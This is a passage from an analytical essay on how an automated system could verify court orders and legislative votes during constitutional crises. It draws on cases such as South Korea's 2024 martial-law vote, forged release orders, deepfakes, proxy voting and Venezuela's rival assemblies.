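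This was a sensible way to protect informants, but it means a genuine order may be missing from the official record after an attack. A machine that treated "not in the database" as "never issued" would reject real rulings. The weakness will last for some time. Bloomberg Law's *US Courts Speed Up Plans for New Case System After Cyber Attacks* (2026) reported in March that the courts had brought forward the replacement of the system by two to three years, and that six district courts were due to start testing parts of the new one during 2026.

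### Forged paper in Florida and Honduras

In autumn 2013, a Florida prison released two men, Joseph Jenkins and Charles Walker, who were serving life sentences for separate murders. Forged court orders had cut each sentence to 15 years. The orders had copies of the signature of Belvin Perry, the chief judge in Orlando, and reached the prison service through the court clerk's office, as genuine orders would. The clerk's staff processed the orders and the prison staff relied on the clerk, without anyone checking with Perry.

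After their release, both men went to the county jail to register as felons, as the law required. Staff took their fingerprints and photographs and let them go. Registration did not work as a second check because the jail had no reason to doubt a release that the prison service had already recorded. The forgery was discovered because relatives of one of the murder victims learned of the release and contacted prosecutors. Police recaptured both men in October, and the prison service began confirming with the judge any order that shortened a sentence.

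Calling the judge takes little effort and would have stopped both releases. The call works only if the staff take the judge's number from their own records, not from the document. In a constitutional crisis, the judge may be in hiding or under arrest, so an automated system needs instructions for when nobody answers.

In Honduras, a disputed resignation letter fooled Congress, or was at least useful to it. On June 28, 2009, soldiers seized President Manuel Zelaya and flew him to Costa Rica. Later that day, an official read Congress a resignation letter that was dated three days earlier and bore Zelaya's signature. From Costa Rica, Zelaya denied writing it. Congress accepted the letter, voted to remove him for his conduct in office and swore in the president of Congress, Roberto Micheletti, as his successor.

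Zelaya, the letter's supposed author, was alive, reachable and contradicting it in public, which is about as good a check as anyone could hope for. His denial made no difference because the people acting on the letter wanted him gone. Members of Congress really did vote, and if each had signed the result with a secret key, every signature would have been valid. A machine that verified only the vote would have missed the dispute over the letter. The separate vote to remove him was also a warning sign, since it would have been unnecessary if he had already resigned.

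### Staged hearings and fabricated scenes

In August 2024, fraudsters convinced S. P. Oswal, the head of the Indian textile company Vardhman, that he was a suspect in a money-laundering case. Posing as federal investigators, they kept him under watch by video call and told him not to speak to anyone. They then staged an online hearing of India's Supreme Court, with one of them playing the chief justice, and sent him a fake court order with a seal. Oswal transferred 70 million rupees (about $830,000), most of which police later recovered.

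Oswal said afterwards that he had heard the judge speak and bang a gavel but had not seen the judge's face. The hearing did not have to be very convincing, because everything he knew about the case came from the fraudsters, who had persuaded him not to ask anyone else. A machine whose only network connection runs through the interior ministry would similarly receive all its information through one party.

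In December 2025, a fabricated video news report of a coup in France spread on Facebook and drew millions of views. President Emmanuel Macron said that an African head of state had seen it and written to him in concern. Macron also said that Facebook's owner, Meta, at first refused to take the video down because it did not break the company's rules. The video fooled or at least worried a leader who had diplomats and advisers. Unlike Oswal, who had given up any separate way to check, this leader could clear the matter up with a message to Macron.

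On January 3, 2026, President Trump announced that US forces had captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The capture was real, but no official photograph of it appeared for the rest of the morning, and AI-generated ones appeared instead. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* examined several of them with SynthID, a Google tool that looks for the hidden watermark in images made with Google's own AI.

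For one set of airfield pictures, the tool found the watermark with very high confidence over large areas. The most widely shared picture, which showed Maduro between two US drug enforcement agents, was harder to check because it appeared to be a photograph of a television screen, and photographing a screen makes the watermark harder to detect. The fact-checkers found a clearer copy, but the tool detected the watermark only in small areas of it. They thought this might be because someone had added grain and a date stamp. Trump later posted a photograph of Maduro in different clothes.

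The capture was real, although the pictures were fake. Some chatbots did deny that morning that it had happened, but for other reasons. A detector assesses whether a picture is authentic, not whether the event happened. The machine in the parliament building therefore shouldn't treat a fake video of members voting as evidence that they didn't vote. An opponent of the resolution could circulate such a video to make the real vote look invented.

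### How well people and software detect fabrications

People are poor at spotting synthetic media by eye or ear. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined the results of 56 papers with about 86,000 participants in total. On average, participants were right 55.5% of the time, and 57% of the time for video. The margin of error included 50%, the result expected from guessing.

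Software does better in some tests, but its results depend heavily on the material. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested leading open-source detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024, taken from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The detectors' AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older academic test sets. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item. Commercial detectors did better, and the best classified about 78% of videos correctly, but they did not match human forensic analysts. Video generators have improved a great deal since 2024.

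Checking whether a document has been altered is much easier with an original to compare it with. WarrInt, the prototype for US court orders, did well because each order carried a signed list of its words. Software without such a list can check only the document's appearance, which is a poor guide with US court orders.

Even good laboratory figures would overstate how well a detector works in a crisis, partly because the reliability of its results depends on the mix of real and fake material. Suppose a detector is right 90% of the time on both, and the machine receives 1,000 clips about the vote. If 20 are fake, the detector flags 18 of them and also 98 genuine clips, so about five out of six flagged clips are genuine. If the ministry's supporters flood the network and 980 clips are fake, the detector passes 98 fakes and 18 genuine clips, so about five out of six clips that pass are fake.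 The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but nobody knows during a crisis which case applies.

Test sets also contain fakes that people made for other purposes, often before the detector existed, but someone attacking a particular machine can keep trying. If a detector catches 90% of fakes and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is 88%. Real attempts would resemble one another, so the chance could be lower, but it would still be far above the 10% chance for a single attempt.

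Verification is even harder when time is short and the images are poor. The fact-checkers who examined the Maduro pictures could look for a cleaner copy and compare the aircraft and insignia with verified reports. If soldiers were already at the doors, an automated system might have only a compressed clip of a dark chamber, filmed from a phone screen.

None of these detectors would have caught the false release orders in Brazil. They look for traces of editing or artificial generation, and an order that someone types into the court's own database with a stolen password has none. To catch one, the machine would need information from outside that database, such as confirmation from the judge by phone or a notice from the court that published the decision.

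## How can a system tell whether a vote or ruling followed the required procedure?

A phone call to the judge or clerk can confirm that an official act is real, but not that it followed the required procedure. On one recent night in Seoul, someone watching television could have checked most of the procedure within minutes.

### South Korea, December 3–4, 2024

President Yoon declared martial law on television at 10:28 p.m. About 1,900 police officers blocked the entrances to the National Assembly, according to the Blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law (2024). Article 77 of the constitution lets the Assembly demand an end to martial law by a majority of all its members, and the president must then comply. The Assembly has 300 seats, so the demand needs 151 votes, however many members attend. Human Rights Watch reported that an army colonel later said commanders had ordered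 him to stop more than 150 members, enough to pass the demand, from gathering.

Woo Won-shik, the Assembly's Speaker, climbed over the fence to get in. As special forces soldiers advanced on the chamber, anxious members urged him to skip steps and hold the vote. He refused and told them that correct procedure mattered even more at such a moment, according to Al Jazeera's *Unlikely political 'Thor' emerges from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2024). At about 1 a.m., all 190 members present voted to demand that Yoon lift martial law.

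Most of the times below come from Woo's spokesperson, as reported in Korea Daily's *Fence-hopping Assembly speaker springs into action after declaration of martial law*.

| Time | Event | What an outside system could have observed |
|---|---|---|
| 10:28 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law | The television address |
| About 10:57 p.m. | Woo climbs the fence | Photographs and videos of members trying to get past the police |
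| About midnight | Soldiers break windows to enter the main building | News footage of the attack, but no sign yet of a vote |
| About 1 a.m. | The Assembly votes 190–0 | A live broadcast of the chamber, the count and Woo's announcement of the result |
| 2:16 a.m. | Woo's office confirms that the defence ministry has the resolution | Only the word of Woo's office, unless the ministry also confirmed it |
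| About 4:30 a.m. | Yoon lifts martial law | A second television address and reports of a cabinet meeting |
| 5:54 a.m. | Woo adjourns the session | The end of the sitting |

At 1 a.m., a system following the broadcast could have established that the elected Speaker was in the chair, that the motion was the one Article 77 describes, and that the 190 votes exceeded the required 151. It could not have told from the pictures whether all 190 people were sitting members, but this doubt was unimportant because 40 of the votes would have had to be invalid to change the result. It also could not easily have told whether officials had put the motion on the agenda properly, though Woo's stubbornness helped here. Yoo Junghoon, a lawyer and columnist, told Al Jazeera that even opponents of Yoon's later impeachment could not find fault with the process.

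Police had kept some of the 110 absent members out, but their absence could not have helped the motion. Article 77 requires a majority of all members, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. If the law had required only a majority of those present, the police could have decided the result by choosing whom to let in. A system should therefore scrutinize a vote held behind a police cordon more closely when the law counts only the members present.

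The vote did not settle whether martial law had ended. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law when the Assembly demands it, but leaves open whether it continues until he does. The Korea Times' *National Assembly votes unanimously to repeal martial law* reported that Woo declared martial law "null and void" and told the soldiers to leave. But according to Lake's *YTN-Def Min Says Martial Law Remains In Place Until Pres. Lifts It*, the broadcaster YTN reported after the vote that the defence ministry considered martial law in force until the president gave other instructions. Soldiers had conflicting guidance for about three and a half hours. The Asia Business Daily's *Woo Won-sik "Emergency Martial Law Must Be Lifted"* reported that all the troops and police left the main building after Woo spoke, while a report that Lake quotes had some of them still inside, waiting for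 orders.

South Korea's National Assembly voted to demand that President Yoon lift martial law, but the vote did not itself lift it. A rule that made machines stand down only when a vote cancelled an order would not have covered this vote. Designers would have to decide in advance whether a binding demand is enough. There is a strong case that it should be, because otherwise a president could keep the machines running by delaying. Yoon said in his second address that he was waiting for enough ministers to arrive for a cabinet quorum.

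Sources disagree even on when martial law ended. *FALQs*, a post by Umeda for the Law Library of Congress, gives the time as 2:30 a.m., two hours earlier than the Korean reports. A system that relied on this reputable foreign summary would have got a basic fact wrong.

### When 195 members were too few

Four days later, the opposition's motion to impeach Yoon failed, although more members took part than in the earlier vote. Impeachment takes two-thirds of all members, or 200. Nearly all the governing party's members walked out. The opposition's floor leader read out their names from the podium, and crowds watching the live broadcast outside chanted them too, according to The Korea Times (2024). Two came back. Woo kept the session open for hours and closed it at about 9:20 p.m. Only 195 members had taken part, so the motion failed without a count of the ballots. JURIST's *South Korea president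 survives impeachment attempt in National Assembly* describes the shortfall as a missing quorum.

A system that had learned from December 3 that 151 votes were enough would have got this wrong. A system has to read the text of the motion to identify the kind of decision before it can look up the threshold.

The second attempt, on December 14, passed with 204 votes in favour, 85 against, three abstentions and eight invalid ballots. The membership had changed two days earlier, when Cho Kuk, who led a small opposition party, lost his seat because the Supreme Court upheld his conviction for fraud. The next candidate on his party's list replaced him in time to vote. The ballot was secret, so no outsider could have checked the total against how each member voted.

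Another objection to the second impeachment motion was that South Korean law forbids the Assembly to take up a rejected motion again in the same session. The Constitutional Court dismissed this objection when it removed Yoon from office on April 4, 2025. According to the translation in The Korea Herald's *SPECIAL NOTE*, the court reasoned that the first motion belonged to the 418th session and the second to the 419th. A system would have needed the session numbers as well as the vote count to assess the objection, and its answer would not have been certain until the court ruled almost four months after the vote.

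In between, the Assembly disputed which threshold applied. On December 27 it impeached Han Duck-soo, the prime minister who had become acting president, with 192 votes, a count that nobody disputed. Impeachment takes 151 votes for a prime minister and 200 for a president. Woo ruled that 151 were enough, and members of the governing party shouted that he was wrong. Han stepped aside. The Constitutional Court reinstated him in March 2025 for other reasons, but six of its eight justices accepted the lower threshold, while two insisted on 200.

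### Signatures, journals and witnesses

Courts have argued for more than a century about what evidence can prove that a legislature passed a bill. American judges have developed three rules, and a designer could build an automated system around any of them.

The simplest method is to trust the signatures of the presiding officers. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), importers who objected to a new tariff argued that a section of the bill had passed Congress but was missing from the final text, and they tried to prove it from the official journals of the two houses. The Supreme Court refused to consider the journals because the Speaker of the House and the president of the Senate had signed the final text, known as the enrolled bill, and it treated their signatures as conclusive. It thought the chance that both officers would conspire to pass off a false bill was "too remote to be seriously considered",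 as Graves (2025) recounts in *Texas v. Bondi*.

A machine can apply this enrolled-bill rule in a few seconds with two public keys, and nobody can hold up a valid vote by producing a doubtful video. But the rule works only if the presiding officers are honest and acting freely. The Court could call a conspiracy remote because it was thinking of ordinary politics. In a coup, soldiers may be standing beside the Speaker, or two people may both claim to be Speaker, as in Venezuela in 2020.

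The rule also lets honest mistakes stand. In 2005 the US Senate voted to limit Medicare's rental payments for some medical equipment to 13 months. A clerk wrote 36 months in the copy sent to the House, which passed that version. Someone changed the number back before the presiding officers signed, so the president signed a text that the House had never voted on. A federal appeals court applied *Field v. Clark* in 2007 and refused to examine the discrepancy.

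A system could also consult the official journal. On the same day as *Field v. Clark*, the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Ballin*, which concerned a tariff on woollen cloth. House members used to block bills by sitting in the chamber and refusing to vote, which left too few recorded votes for a quorum. A new House rule let the Speaker count these members toward the quorum. Only 138 members voted for the cloth bill, but the Speaker added dozens of silent members and reached 212, which was enough. The journal listed their names, and the Court upheld the count.

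*Ballin* offers limited support for using journals because the Court only assumed that it could consult the journal, adding that if it did, it had to take the journal as true. It held more firmly that each house may choose its own counting method, provided that the method respects the constitution and is reasonably related to what it is supposed to measure.

A machine can check much more from a journal than from two signatures. A journal can contain the names, the total, the time and the type of motion, which the machine can compare with its stored list of members and thresholds. But staff who answer to the presiding officer usually write the journal, and they often publish it the next day or later. Legislators also sometimes agree to record something false. Some American state legislatures have stopped the clock just before midnight on the last day of a session so that the journal would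 show late bills passing on time.

The remaining option is to admit any evidence, including testimony, recordings and newspaper reports. Kentucky's highest court adopted a version of this in 1980, in a case about a statute that had received fewer votes in the state's House than the constitution required. The court kept a presumption that a signed bill is valid, but allowed challengers to overcome it with clear and convincing evidence. It reasoned that the old rule dated from a time when legislatures kept poor records, and that electronic record-keeping had removed that justification.

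Counting every piece of evidence is the only rule that could expose a Speaker and a clerk who lied together, but it is also the slowest and the easiest to abuse. The machine in the parliament building has minutes to decide and, unlike a court, cannot hear witnesses for weeks or punish perjury. Under this rule, the interior ministry can send a hundred fabricated clips of an empty chamber and leave the machine unable to accept any vote.

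Pictures of an empty chamber would not prove much. The US Senate presumes that a quorum is present until a senator questions it, and often acts by unanimous consent with hardly anyone in the room. Graves cites a brief in which Senator Mitch McConnell points out that the Senate confirmed 69 Supreme Court justices this way and once promoted 422 senior military officers in a day. A system that required a quorum to be visible on video would have rejected the confirmations of nearly three-fifths of the Supreme Court justices in American history. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), the Supreme Court said that judges can't easily determine who is on the Senate floor, and that it would accept the Senate's own record of a quorum if the Senate had followed a valid rule.

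Kentucky's presumption suggests a way to combine the three. The machine could require both a signed text and a journal entry with names before it accepts a vote, and use other evidence only to cast doubt on them. A video could then lead it to treat a vote as contested, meaning that the evidence does not settle whether the vote is valid, but could never establish a vote that no official record shows. This protects against invented votes better than against suppressed ones, because if the government has detained the clerk, members may hold a valid vote that never gets a journal entry.

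### The dispute over proxy voting

An accurate record of a vote may not settle whether the vote followed the required procedure, as a case from Texas shows. In May 2020, because of COVID-19, the US House of Representatives let an absent member authorise a colleague, by signed letter, to vote and to record the member's presence. Members represented by proxy counted towards the quorum. On December 23, 2022, the House used the rule to pass a $1.7 trillion spending bill by 225 votes to 201, with one member voting "present". Of those 427 members, 226 took part by proxy.

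During the vote, Representative Chip Roy of Texas pointed out that most members weren't there and asked whether he could have the people in the chamber counted. The presiding officer replied that a quorum was present under the House's rules. The Senate then passed the bill, the presiding officers signed it, and President Biden signed it into law.

Texas sued in 2023. It wanted to keep the money it received under the law, so it challenged only two small parts, chiefly the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, which requires employers to make allowances for pregnancy and childbirth. The constitution says that a majority of each house "shall constitute a Quorum to do Business", and Texas argued that this requires members to be physically present. The federal government replied that *Field v. Clark* barred courts from examining whether the House had a quorum, and that even if they could, the House was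 entitled to count proxies.

The answer has changed repeatedly:

- In 2024 a federal trial judge agreed with Texas and barred the government from enforcing the pregnancy provisions against the state.
- In August 2025 a panel of the Fifth Circuit appeals court reversed this by two votes to one. Graves, who wrote for the majority, found nothing in the constitution's text that requires members to be physically present.
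- In January 2026 the full appeals court took the case and vacated the panel's decision, as Bloomberg Law's *US Congress Covid Proxy Vote Gets Full Fifth Circuit Review* (2026) reported.
- On November 20, 2026, the full court sided with Texas by nine votes to eight. Wilson (2026), in *Texas v. Blanche*, wrote for the majority that members must be present and that "proxy presence" does not count.

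According to Durbin (2026) in *Appeals court says federal law requiring accommodations for pregnant workers is unconstitutional*, the eight dissenters noted that no member had objected to the lack of a quorum. Wilson's account of Roy's questions makes the absence of an objection seem less decisive, though Roy only reserved a right to object. A Better Balance, an advocacy group that campaigned for the law, expects an appeal to the Supreme Court.

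Judges Graves and Wilson disagreed about proxies, but both concluded that the enrolled-bill rule does not apply when nobody disputes the facts. The signatures on an enrolled bill prevent a court from reexamining what happened on the floor, but the court can still decide whether it was constitutional. So a system that followed *Field v. Clark* and checked only the signatures would accept more bills than an American court would.

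Even with the complete record that night, a machine could not have determined whether the law was valid. The House published which members had used proxies, but the law's validity depended on a legal question that took nearly four years to answer and was decided by one judge's vote. The judges also differed slightly on the count. Graves gives 205 votes cast in person, mistakenly including four members who did not vote, while the totals in Wilson's opinion leave 201. Both numbers fall short of 216, a majority of the 431 members then in office, so the error made no difference here, but it would matter in a closer case.

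The ruling's scope is also unclear. The order that the court upheld protects Texas from enforcement of the law. Durbin reports that the law's supporters think the decision invalidates it throughout Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, the three states the court covers. The law remains in force elsewhere. The rest of the spending bill passed by the same vote, and nobody in this case asked the court to strike it down. A system therefore cannot store a single answer to whether the vote was valid.

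Members of parliament who can't get past a police cordon will want to vote by video link or through a colleague, and the 151 digital signatures in the earlier example could come from anywhere. Unless the law already allows remote and proxy voting, the government will say that the vote never had a quorum, and it may be right. A legislature that wants automated systems to recognise such votes should settle the rules for them before a crisis.

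### How many votes are a majority of 300?

The number of votes required can be uncertain even when every member is present. Suppose the parliament in the earlier example has 300 seats, but ten are vacant and a disputed court ruling has suspended five members. The resolution to void the interior ministry's order gets 148 votes. The law requires "a majority of members", which means half of them, rounded down, plus one.

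| Who counts as a member | Members | Votes needed | Result with 148 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every seat | 300 | 151 | Fails |
| Every filled seat | 290 | 146 | Passes |
| Every filled seat except those of the suspended members | 285 | 143 | Passes |

The problem is harder if the suspended members were among the 148. If all five voted yes and their suspension is valid, only 143 votes remain. That is exactly enough if their seats are also subtracted from the total, but three short if their seats still count. To choose between these results, the system would have to determine whether the suspension was lawful by applying the same checks to the court's ruling as to parliament's vote.

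A similar case arose in Venezuela after the opposition won 112 of 167 seats in December 2015, exactly the two-thirds it needed for the most important decisions. The Supreme Court then suspended four newly elected members, three of them from the opposition. The opposition's remaining 109 members were still two-thirds of the legislature if the total excluded the suspended members (163), but not if it included them (167).

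The machine can sometimes avoid choosing a reading of the law by calculating the result under each plausible one and checking whether they agree. In the example, 156 votes would be enough under every reading, even if all five suspended members' votes were struck out, and 142 would be too few under any. Between those numbers, the result may depend on who voted and what the law means, so the machine should treat it as contested unless the details settle it. The 190 votes in Seoul would have passed this test easily.

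This only works if the designers have thought of the right readings. Few people would have listed "proxies don't count" before 2020. A wide margin doesn't protect against such a mistake, because one legal point can disqualify 226 people at once. Designers can at least ask the legislature to publish the number required for each type of decision and to say how vacancies and suspensions affect it. The clerk could then update the figure whenever a seat changes hands.

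### The wrong procedure and the unrecorded vote

On February 22, 2014, after months of protest and days of killing in Kyiv, Ukraine's parliament voted 328 to 0 to remove President Viktor Yanukovych, who had left the capital the night before. Under the constitution, impeachment required the votes of three-quarters of the 450 seats, or 338, as well as an investigation and opinions from two courts. Parliament resolved that Yanukovych had withdrawn from his duties in an unconstitutional way, and it called an election. It did not describe its decision as an impeachment, and such a withdrawal was not among the four ways the constitution listed for a presidency to end early.

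None of the three rules of proof would have settled whether this vote followed the required procedure. The signed resolution, the electronic record and the witnesses all agreed that 328 members had voted for the resolution. If it was in effect an impeachment, it was ten votes short and had skipped most of the required steps. If it was an ordinary resolution, it needed only 226 votes and passed comfortably, but it is unclear what gave parliament the power to remove a president that way. Its defenders answer that the constitution had no procedure for a president who runs away and that somebody had to govern. That may be a good political argument, and many governments accepted the result, but an automated system should not judge it. The system could have reported only that the vote was authentic and that the stated procedure did not match any in the constitution.

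Sri Lanka had the opposite problem in November 2018, when the legal threshold was clear but the count was uncertain. President Maithripala Sirisena had dismissed the prime minister, appointed Mahinda Rajapaksa in his place and then dissolved parliament. The Supreme Court suspended the dissolution on November 13. Parliament met the next day and, amid uproar, the Speaker called a voice vote on a motion of no confidence in Rajapaksa's government. Members shouted yes or no, and he declared the motion carried. Sirisena refused to accept the result. On November 16 Rajapaksa's supporters threw chairs and chilli powder to stop a second vote. The Speaker, surrounded by police, again took the vote by voice, and Sirisena rejected that result too.

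A machine following the enrolled-bill rule would have accepted the Speaker's word, which was what the president disputed. The journal could record only that the Speaker had heard more yeses than noes. A statement supporting the motion, signed after the first vote by 122 of the 225 members, was more useful evidence. That was nine more than a majority required, so it is good evidence of how the vote would have gone if the Speaker had been able to count it. But the statement is not a vote, and it could not replace one in a country whose rules required members to vote in the chamber.

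Later events made up for the missing count. On November 29 members voted 123 to 0 to cut off funds to the prime minister's office. In December the Court of Appeal ordered Rajapaksa and his ministers to stop acting as a government, and the Supreme Court ruled the dissolution unconstitutional. Rajapaksa resigned two days after that ruling. A system that had marked the first voice vote as contested and continued checking for later records would have had firm numbers about two weeks later, which might be soon enough for a budget but would be too late for an order to clear a building.

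### Votes by assemblies that a president has dissolved

Sri Lanka's parliament met with the support of a court order, but when members met in Peru and Madagascar, they had only their own view that the president's decree was unlawful.

On December 7, 2022, President Pedro Castillo of Peru announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, a few hours before it was due to debate his removal. Congress met anyway and removed him within about two hours, by 101 votes to 6 with 10 abstentions. Removal required votes from 87 of the 130 members. Police arrested Castillo the same day and his vice-president took over.

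The vote was valid only if Congress still existed, so a machine would have had to check first whether the dissolution was lawful. This would have been fairly easy, because Peru's constitution lets a president dissolve Congress only after Congress has refused confidence in two cabinets, and Congress had not done so. Those refusals are public events with recorded votes, so the machine could have looked for them in the journal. The armed forces and police also announced jointly that they would not support the dissolution.

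The removal was also open to a procedural challenge. Congress's rules required a wait of several days before a vote on removing a president, unless four-fifths of the members (104 of 130) agreed to skip it. Castillo's lawyers argued that the 101 votes for removal, though more than enough to remove him, could not authorise an immediate decision. Congress's defenders could reply that it could not be expected to wait three days while a president was trying to abolish it. A system that checked the total only against the 87 votes needed for removal would have missed this dispute.

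Madagascar's case was less clear. On October 14, 2025, after weeks of protests and a mutiny by an elite army unit, President Andry Rajoelina dissolved the National Assembly by decree from an undisclosed location. Members met within hours and voted to remove him, with 130 of 163 in favour, above the two-thirds threshold of 109. Rajoelina's office called the session baseless.

Unlike Castillo, Rajoelina had a general power to dissolve the Assembly, provided that he consulted certain officials first. Opposition leaders said that he had not consulted the head of the Assembly, which would make the decree invalid. But a consultation can be a private phone call that no journal records, and each side has a reason to lie about whether it happened. A machine could have confirmed the vote, the total and the threshold, but not whether the people voting were still members of the Assembly. The army took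 power that same afternoon, and the constitutional court invited the army's colonel to lead the country.

In both countries, the system has to test the dissolution against the conditions the constitution sets for it, rather than rely on the order of events. If a deference rule followed the latest official act, the assemblies would have won because they voted after the decree, but a president could win next time by issuing a second decree after the vote. If the rule followed the earliest act, any president could disable the legislature by acting first. Where the constitutional conditions are public, as in Peru, the system has a reasonable chance of judging the dissolution correctly.

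### Counting judges

Court rulings are easier to check than votes in one respect, because a ruling normally lists the judges who made it. A machine can count the judges, compare the number with the legal minimum, and check whether each held office on the day of the ruling.

Kenya provides a simple example. On October 25, 2017, the day before a repeat presidential election, its Supreme Court was due to hear a petition to postpone the vote. Chief Justice David Maraga announced on television that the court could not sit, and the election went ahead. The constitution required five of the court's seven judges, but only he and one colleague had come. One judge was ill abroad, and the deputy chief justice stayed away after gunmen shot and wounded her driver the evening before.

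If the two judges who did come had signed an order postponing the election, it would have had genuine signatures and the court's seal, and a machine that tested only authenticity would have acted on it. A machine that also checked for the required five judges would have rejected it. But the minimum varies with the type of decision. Many courts let a single judge issue a temporary order, so one signature may be enough for a stay but not for a final judgment. The machine needs a table of minimums for each court and type of order, much as it needs a table of voting thresholds for parliament.

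A ruling's validity can also depend on whether each judge was still eligible to vote. In 2018 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit published a decision on equal pay that counted the vote of Judge Stephen Reinhardt, who had died 11 days earlier. He had written the opinion and voted before his death, and without him it had no majority. The Supreme Court threw the decision out the next year, noting that federal judges are appointed for life, not for eternity. A system with an up-to-date list of judges could have caught the problem on the day of publication. It would be harder for the system to detect that a judge should have stepped aside because of a personal interest, or that a chief justice had picked a friendly panel, because counting names reveals neither problem.

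The minimum number of judges needed to hear a case can change during a crisis. South Korean law requires at least seven of the Constitutional Court's nine justices. In October 2024, three were about to retire and the Assembly had not chosen successors. An official whose impeachment trial would have stalled asked the court to suspend the requirement, and the court agreed three days before the retirements. When Yoon's case arrived in December, the court had six justices, and lawyers disagreed about whether six could remove a president. The acting president appointed two more at the end of the month, and all eight later voted to remove Yoon. Until those two joined, an automated system that still required seven justices would have been applying a suspended rule.

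## What if two bodies both claim to be the legislature or the court?

Checking a vote or ruling against a list of members or judges works only if everyone accepts the same list, and in some crises there are two. Suppose the members whom the police kept out of the parliament building meet in a hotel, elect a speaker and vote to declare the interior ministry's order void. The members inside elect a different speaker and vote to uphold the order. Both resolutions reach the security system unaltered and with valid digital signatures. Both name parliament as their author, but the two groups dispute which of them is parliament.

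If the machine accepted only the clerk's key, it would recognize whichever group the clerk had joined, so a single employee would determine which group it treated as parliament.

### Hart's rule of recognition

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known account of what makes a body's acts law. In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart traces an English council's by-law back to its source. The by-law is valid because a minister's order allowed it, the order because a statute allowed it, and the statute because whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. No higher rule makes that last rule valid. Hart calls it the rule of recognition, and it exists only because judges and other officials in fact use it to identify the law.

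What the rule contains is therefore a question of fact about how officials behave. An outside observer can answer it by reporting that people in England recognise as law whatever Parliament enacts. A judge who says "it is the law that" accepts the rule and applies it. While officials disagree, a machine can report what they recognise as law without joining the dispute, but it takes a side if it declares what the law is.

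Hart thought that ordinary people could obey the law for any reason, including fear, but that officials had to share the same standards. He describes what happened when they stopped doing so in South Africa in the early 1950s. Parliament passed laws that the courts declared invalid. It then created a special court of appeal, which reversed the judges' decisions, and the judges declared that court invalid too. The two sides could have gone on overruling each other forever if the government had not given up. Hart thinks one can only describe such a split while it lasts and note the danger to the legal system, so he does not say who was right.

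So a machine can't always resolve a dispute between rival bodies by collecting more evidence, because the shared practice that would settle it may have broken down. But Hart also points out that most legal business would have gone on as before, since South African officials still agreed about everything else. A split over one issue therefore doesn't justify doubting unrelated legal decisions, such as divorces and speeding fines.

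Establishing what officials accept is slow even in calm times. Friedman (2017), in *An Empirical Inquiry into the Foundations of South African Law*, tested Hart's theory by interviewing 12 past and present justices of South Africa's Constitutional Court. Howarth and Stark, in *H.L.A. Hart's secondary rules*, investigated whether British officials who are not judges share one view of those secondary rules. A machine with eight minutes must rely on what officials say and do in public.

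### Two speakers in Caracas

By the evening of January 5, 2020, two people claimed to be speaker of Venezuela's National Assembly, which had 167 seats and a quorum of 84. The incumbent, opposition leader Juan Guaidó, had claimed to be the country's interim president for a year. He argued that President Maduro's re-election was illegitimate and that the constitution therefore passed the presidency to the speaker, so if he lost that post, he would lose the basis for his claim.

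On the day of the annual vote for speaker, the National Guard surrounded the building and checked members' identities at the gate. According to Caracas Chronicles' *The Takeover of the National Assembly* (2020), the officer in charge had orders to take a roll call of those attending, to simulate a quorum. Guaidó and some two dozen members waiting outside were not on the officer's list. Inside, a few government supporters rushed the dais. Luis Parra, a little-known member whose opposition party had expelled him, claimed victory after a show of hands. That evening, 100 members met at the offices of the newspaper *El Nacional* and re-elected Guaidó.

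The two sides had very different records to offer:

| | Parra | Guaidó |
|---|---|---|
| Place | The Assembly's chamber | A newspaper's offices |
| Members present | 140 by his first account, 150 by his second | At least the 100 who voted |
| Votes in favour | 86 by his first account, 81 by his second | 100 |
| Method | Show of hands | Roll call |
| Names of those who voted for him | None | The roll call |

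Parra said he had called the roll, but without a list, as Caracas Chronicles' *Lunch Break* (2020) noted the next day. He told reporters that 30 of his 81 votes came from the opposition but acknowledged he didn't know exactly who had voted for him, according to Arkansas Online's *Latest claim to power defended in Venezuela*.

A machine could have tested the totals against each other. Parra's 81 votes and Guaidó's 100 add up to 181, which is 14 more than there were seats, so if both totals were right, votes from at least 14 seats went to both men. That is suspicious but possible, because Venezuelan members have elected alternates who can sit in for them. Attendance is harder to test, since the sessions were hours apart and a member could have gone to both. Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the true balance of forces in Venezuela's National Assembly?*, could compare Guaidó's 100 votes with the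 quorum of 84 but, without a roll call, could only estimate Parra's support.

Each side also objected to the other's procedure. Latino Rebels reported that Parra called the newspaper vote illegitimate because it took place outside the chamber and broke established norms. Freedom House (2020), an American pro-democracy organisation, said that Parra's session had no quorum because the National Guard had kept opposition members out. Mick Wallace, an Irish member of the European Parliament, disagreed in a debate that month, saying that Parra had won properly and that a camera had filmed Guaidó inside the gated area (European Parliament, 2020). Guaidó's side avoided one further dispute because members in exile or in hiding did not vote remotely.

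Guaidó had much better evidence of what the members wanted. But a list of 100 names can't prove that a meeting in a newspaper office is a sitting of the Assembly, and the institutions that controlled the building favoured Parra. In May 2020 Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal of Justice, which had earlier suspended four elected members, declared Parra's leadership valid. The opposition considered the court corrupt, so the ruling did not resolve the dispute.

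### The gold in the Bank of England

The same conflict had already reached London, where the Bank of England held gold worth about $1.95 billion for Venezuela's central bank. The central bank had two boards. Maduro had appointed the head of one, and Guaidó had appointed the other. As the UK Supreme Court's *"Maduro Board" of the Central Bank of Venezuela v "Guaidó Board"* (2021) recounts, Venezuela's institutions had been annulling each other's acts for years. In June 2018 the Assembly declared Maduro's choice of central bank president unconstitutional, and the Supreme Tribunal ruled that declaration unconstitutional. When Guaidó appointed his board in July 2019, the Tribunal annulled the appointment within a week. Checking signatures or seals could not have settled the dispute, because nobody claimed that any of these documents was forged.

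The Bank of England kept the gold and asked a court which board's instructions to follow. Deutsche Bank, which owed the central bank about $120 million and had also received conflicting instructions, paid the money to court-appointed receivers.

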